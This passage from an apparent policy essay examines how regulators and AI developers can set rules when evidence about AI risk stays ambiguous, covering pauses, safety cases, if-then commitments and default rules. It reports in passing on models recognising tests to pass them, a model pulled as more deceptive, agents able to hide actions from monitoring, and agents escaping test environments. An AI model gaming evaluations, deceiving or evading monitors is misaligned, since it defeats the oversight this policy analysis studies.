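where *A* is the total hazard still to come, *m* is the fraction of it that a month of safety research removes, and *w* is the hazard from a month of standing still. This assumes that development afterwards continues as it would have done. At the start of the scenario, *mA* is about 0.119 and *w* only 0.002, so a pause would reduce the risk even if safety research were only 2% as productive as the fitted value. Guaranteeing the ceiling and the deadline takes at least 57%. After month 15.9, a pause of this kind does more harm than good even at the fitted productivity,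 because the existing systems are already very dangerous and less hazard lies ahead.

If research achieves nothing, *m* is zero and the pause only adds danger, unless growing computing power lets the developer move faster afterwards and spend less time at the most dangerous levels. In the scenario, a year's pause at the start lowers the probability of catastrophe by 4.7 percentage points even though nobody has learned anything, but a pause that begins after month 12.8 raises it. The early benefit also depends on Gan's assumption that the danger of each advance grows only in proportion to its speed. If rushing adds more danger than that, catching up could make even an early pause harmful.

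Slowing AI development without stopping it can increase the risk of catastrophe. One proposal in the scenario limits the computing power used to make AI more capable. If safety research achieves nothing, that limit raises the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the developer takes the same dangerous steps and spends longer at every level of capability.

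## Rules that relax precaution as evidence arrives

Regulating AI early may entrench rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) call this the "evidence dilemma" in *International AI Safety Report 2026*. They say that AI systems are rapidly becoming more capable, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is difficult to assess (passage reproduced on the blog barnoldlaw, 2026).

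One response is a conditional rule that specifies in advance what evidence would lead a government to tighten or relax the restrictions. The government can adopt such a rule while its range of probabilities is still wide, but the rule must also cover evidence that leaves the range wide.

### The dispute over evidence-based policy

*Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2025) argues that policy should draw on scientific evidence and help produce it. Where experts disagree about a risk, policymakers can look for ways to get evidence sooner. This position is strongest for measures that make sense under every prior. A regulator can require a developer to run a test and publish the results without first deciding whether the probability of danger is nearer 0.1% or 10%. Stanford HAI's *Top scholars call for evidence-based approach to AI policy* adds that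 policymakers can help scientists form a consensus, including on what remains uncertain, although AI researchers are deeply divided on core issues.

Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell also want policymakers to seek out evidence. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), they object to making strong evidence a precondition for regulating at all. Unprecedented harms leave no record to study, and companies control much of the information about their own systems, so regulators who require a high standard of proof will systematically neglect some risks. They also point out that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries once called for more evidence to delay regulation.

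The historical comparison with tobacco and fossil fuels shows that a demand for evidence can be a delaying tactic, but it can't show that a particular danger is real. People remember those cases partly because the dangers turned out to be real. The point about missing evidence is stronger, because the absence of a catastrophe so far is compatible with both ends of the regulator's range, and a regulator who waits for proof treats it as support for the lower end.

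Waiting is also useful only if there is something to learn from. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about dangerous agents. He now thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI and the attack on Hugging Face. He proposes to slow progress without halting it. His argument depends on current models resembling later ones closely enough for the lessons to carry over, which is uncertain.

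### Conditional rules in practice

The most common conditional rule is the if-then commitment: if a model reaches a certain capability, the developer must have certain safeguards before going further. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR introduced the idea of such company policies in 2023, and twelve existed when it compared them.

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds. A model with "High" capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and needs adequate safeguards before deployment. A model with "Critical" capability could open up new routes, and needs safeguards during development as well. Unlike the regulator's 1% threshold, which is a probability of danger, these thresholds depend on what a model can do, which is easier to test. Someone still has to judge how much risk remains once the safeguards are in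 place.

In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed basing shared thresholds on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. To pass the first threshold, a developer would mainly have to show that people can monitor the model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), which relays TechCrunch's reporting, OpenAI's chief scientist acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the perplexity values OpenAI has published.

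The evidence for passing a threshold increasingly takes the form of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it. OpenAI aims to produce full safety cases in the long term, but acknowledges that it is difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by 18 November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could advance to the next stage.

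The September guidelines address some of the weaknesses of tests. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that developers should track whether models recognise tests, set limits that block further progress, and keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not deployment.

A safety case can be well organised and still leave a high upper probability of danger. Suppose it has four steps that must all hold, and each has at most a 3% chance of being wrong. If nobody knows how the errors are related, the chance that at least one step is wrong could be as high as 12%. Guaranteeing that this chance is below 1%, still without knowing how the errors are related, would require each step to have an error probability below 0.25%.

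Developers have mostly judged this evidence themselves. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations and management decides, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026, resumed on 1 October and announced the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood Research described several vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system that they had found in an earlier review. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood Research had not verified this.

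Amodei's remedy is to embed outside evaluators in each company, with access like that of employees. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that the evaluators could publish their conclusions without Anthropic's editorial control. The company could remove sensitive information, but not a finding merely because it was unfavourable. This would be a considerable improvement on the company's own reports, in which Amodei admits "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). But evaluators who can only check and report cannot stop a release. Amodei had called in June for a government agency with that power, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*.

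### When the evidence stays ambiguous

A rule is easier to write when test results are clearly bad. OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after tests found it more deceptive than its predecessor and more inclined to go beyond its instructions, as Zvi Mowshowitz recounts in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. It is harder to write a rule for a developer that can show neither that its model is safe nor that it is dangerous.

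Anthropic changed its answer to this in February 2026, when it published version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's set of if-then commitments. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* relays Nathan Calvin's complaint that the new version abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop if it can't provide enough assurance about risk. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change has a serious rationale, because a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. But it means that Anthropic's decision to pause can depend on its competitors' progress as well as on the evidence about its own model. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements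 if a competitor releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, provided that the adjustment doesn't increase the overall risk.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* describes two delays that Anthropic has since added. The company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, although Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days. This wait ends on schedule whatever anyone learns in the meantime. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model from November to January, and will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then. An extension therefore depends on evidence, but Anthropic has to decide what progress would be enough.

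One of OpenAI's operating rules is much clearer. When its monitoring flags a likely violation of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026).

### Which way the default points

The rule "restrict unless danger is ruled out" depends on the upper probability, while "release unless danger is shown" depends on the lower one. The table applies both rules to the regulator with a 1% threshold.

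| Evidence | Range | Restrict unless danger is ruled out | Release unless danger is shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% to 10% | Hold | Release |
| Two passes, known reliability | 0.0012% to 0.14% | Release | Release |
| One failure, known reliability | 0.89% to 50% | Hold | Release |
| Two failures, known reliability | 7.5% to 90% | Hold | Hold |
| One pass, test that dangerous systems may recognise | 0.011% to 10.5% | Hold | Release |
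| One failure, test that dangerous systems may recognise | 0.05% to 50% | Hold | Release |

With a test of known reliability, two passes or two failures are enough to make the defaults agree. The other test dilates her range, moving the upper probability further above the threshold and the lower probability further below it. Under the permissive default, even a failure moves the system further from being restricted, because the lower probability falls from 0.1% to 0.05%.

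As long as dangerous systems may pass the test exactly as often as safe ones, no number of further runs can bring the upper probability below 10% or the lower one above 0.1%. Her decision therefore depends only on the default, so she will never release the system under the restrictive default or restrict it under the permissive one.

Defaults also affect who wants to reduce the ambiguity. Under the permissive default, a developer has little reason to find out how often dangerous systems pass its test, since doubt about the test keeps the lower probability low. The restrictive default gives the developer a strong reason to find out, but it also gives anyone who wants to block the system, such as a competitor, a reason to prolong the doubt.

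A permissive default makes sense for most software because people can usually repair the harm it does. For the regulator, wrongly releasing a dangerous system is 99 times as bad as wrongly holding a safe one, so the restrictive default is much easier to defend. OpenAI acted on an upper probability of this kind in August 2026, when it applied its strictest controls to Astra because the model might reach the Critical level. It takes the same approach to AI that improves itself without human involvement. The company said nobody should pursue such AI "unless and until it can be done safely", according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*.

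### A standard for relaxing precaution

A restrictive default needs a way out. Suppose the regulator publishes the following standard before testing begins:

- She will release the system once the upper probability of danger is below 1%, after updating every prior by Bayes' rule on all the test results.
- A test counts only if independent researchers have put a ceiling on how many dangerous systems recognise it and behave well as a result.
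- She needs passes from at least two types of test with different flaws.
- She will restrict the system again if later evidence raises the upper probability above 1%.

The standard has to specify the updating rule. Different rules can lead to opposite decisions after the same result, so anyone free to choose the rule after seeing the result could choose the decision.

In the earlier example, 20% of dangerous systems recognised each of two types of test, and two passes on each type lowered the upper probability to 0.49% if the flaws were independent. Independence would mean that 4% of dangerous systems recognise both types, but with the same four passes she can release the system as long as no more than about 8.8% do. Researchers could try to measure this overlap by giving both types of test to models trained to have hidden dangerous tendencies.

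The standard also determines how much bad news would restore the restrictions. With her upper probability at 0.49%, a finding a little over twice as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one would take her above the threshold. If she thought an incident might be up to three times as likely from a dangerous system, her upper probability would rise to 1.4%. New evidence about the tests could also restore the restrictions. If researchers found that 15% of dangerous systems could recognise both types of test, her upper probability would be 1.7%, even though the system itself had done nothing new.

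Restoring restrictions is useful only if she can still withdraw the system. Nobody can recall a model once its developer has published it for download, so an irreversible release would need a larger margin below the threshold, or access that widens in stages.

Developers already do some of this. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) keeps the original wording of goals that the company has completed or changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic promised to build an internal method for finding ways around its chemical and biological weapons safeguards that would work at least as well as the combined efforts of the outsiders it pays to look for them. It recorded this goal as complete in October, after a comparison with outside searches run between April and September. Anyone can compare the result with the promise, but Anthropic did the assessment itself.

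### Objections to the standard

The standard might never permit release. If nobody can put a useful upper bound on how many dangerous systems recognise a test, the upper probability will stay at 10% and a safe system may remain unused indefinitely. This is a real drawback, but the standard at least directs effort to the research that could end the delay.

The regulator could also allow a limited release to a small group of vetted users. Suppose this brings a tenth of the benefit and caps the damage at 0.5. At a 10% probability of danger, the release is worth 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.04, so she can allow it without any tests. But if the damage could reach 5, the value is −0.41. Agents escaped their test environments in 2026, so it would be hard to treat any such cap as certain.

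Developers may also game the thresholds. Two passes on the regulator's original test would normally lower the 10% prior to 0.14%. A dangerous system has only a 1% chance of passing twice, but a developer that tried 100 pairs of tests in private and reported only a successful pair would have a 63% chance of getting one from such a system. If the regulator knew about the other attempts, her upper probability would fall only to 6.6%. She should count only runs that the developer registered beforehand, and embedded evaluators with access to tamper-proof records could check for unregistered ones. This wouldn't prevent subtler gaming, such as training a model on material that resembles the test. Tests that the developer has never seen would make that harder, though a model might still recognise them as tests.

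A third objection is that a fixed standard prevents the regulator from using judgment just when something unexpected happens. OpenAI accepts that interpreting its proposed standards "will inevitably require some degree of judgment". If the test's reliability is known, the standard requires only what the regulator would choose anyway, because the 10% prior is her worst case before and after every result. Committing to the standard beforehand protects her from pressure to change the threshold or the updating rule once she knows which choice would allow release.

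To handle real surprises, she could keep the power to add restrictions at any time, but relax the standard only for systems whose testing has not yet begun. This rule would prevent her from relaxing the standard for convenience, but it would also block some well-judged relaxations and sometimes delay a system that everyone has come to think is safe. The rule also requires a commitment that the developer can't rewrite, which a voluntary policy doesn't provide. Both companies now ask for legislation. Lehane (2026), in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, supports mandatory national safety requirements on OpenAI's behalf, and Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposes a law that would cover risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on self-improvement and the pace of development. Legislators would still have to decide what happens to a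 system when the evidence about it remains ambiguous.
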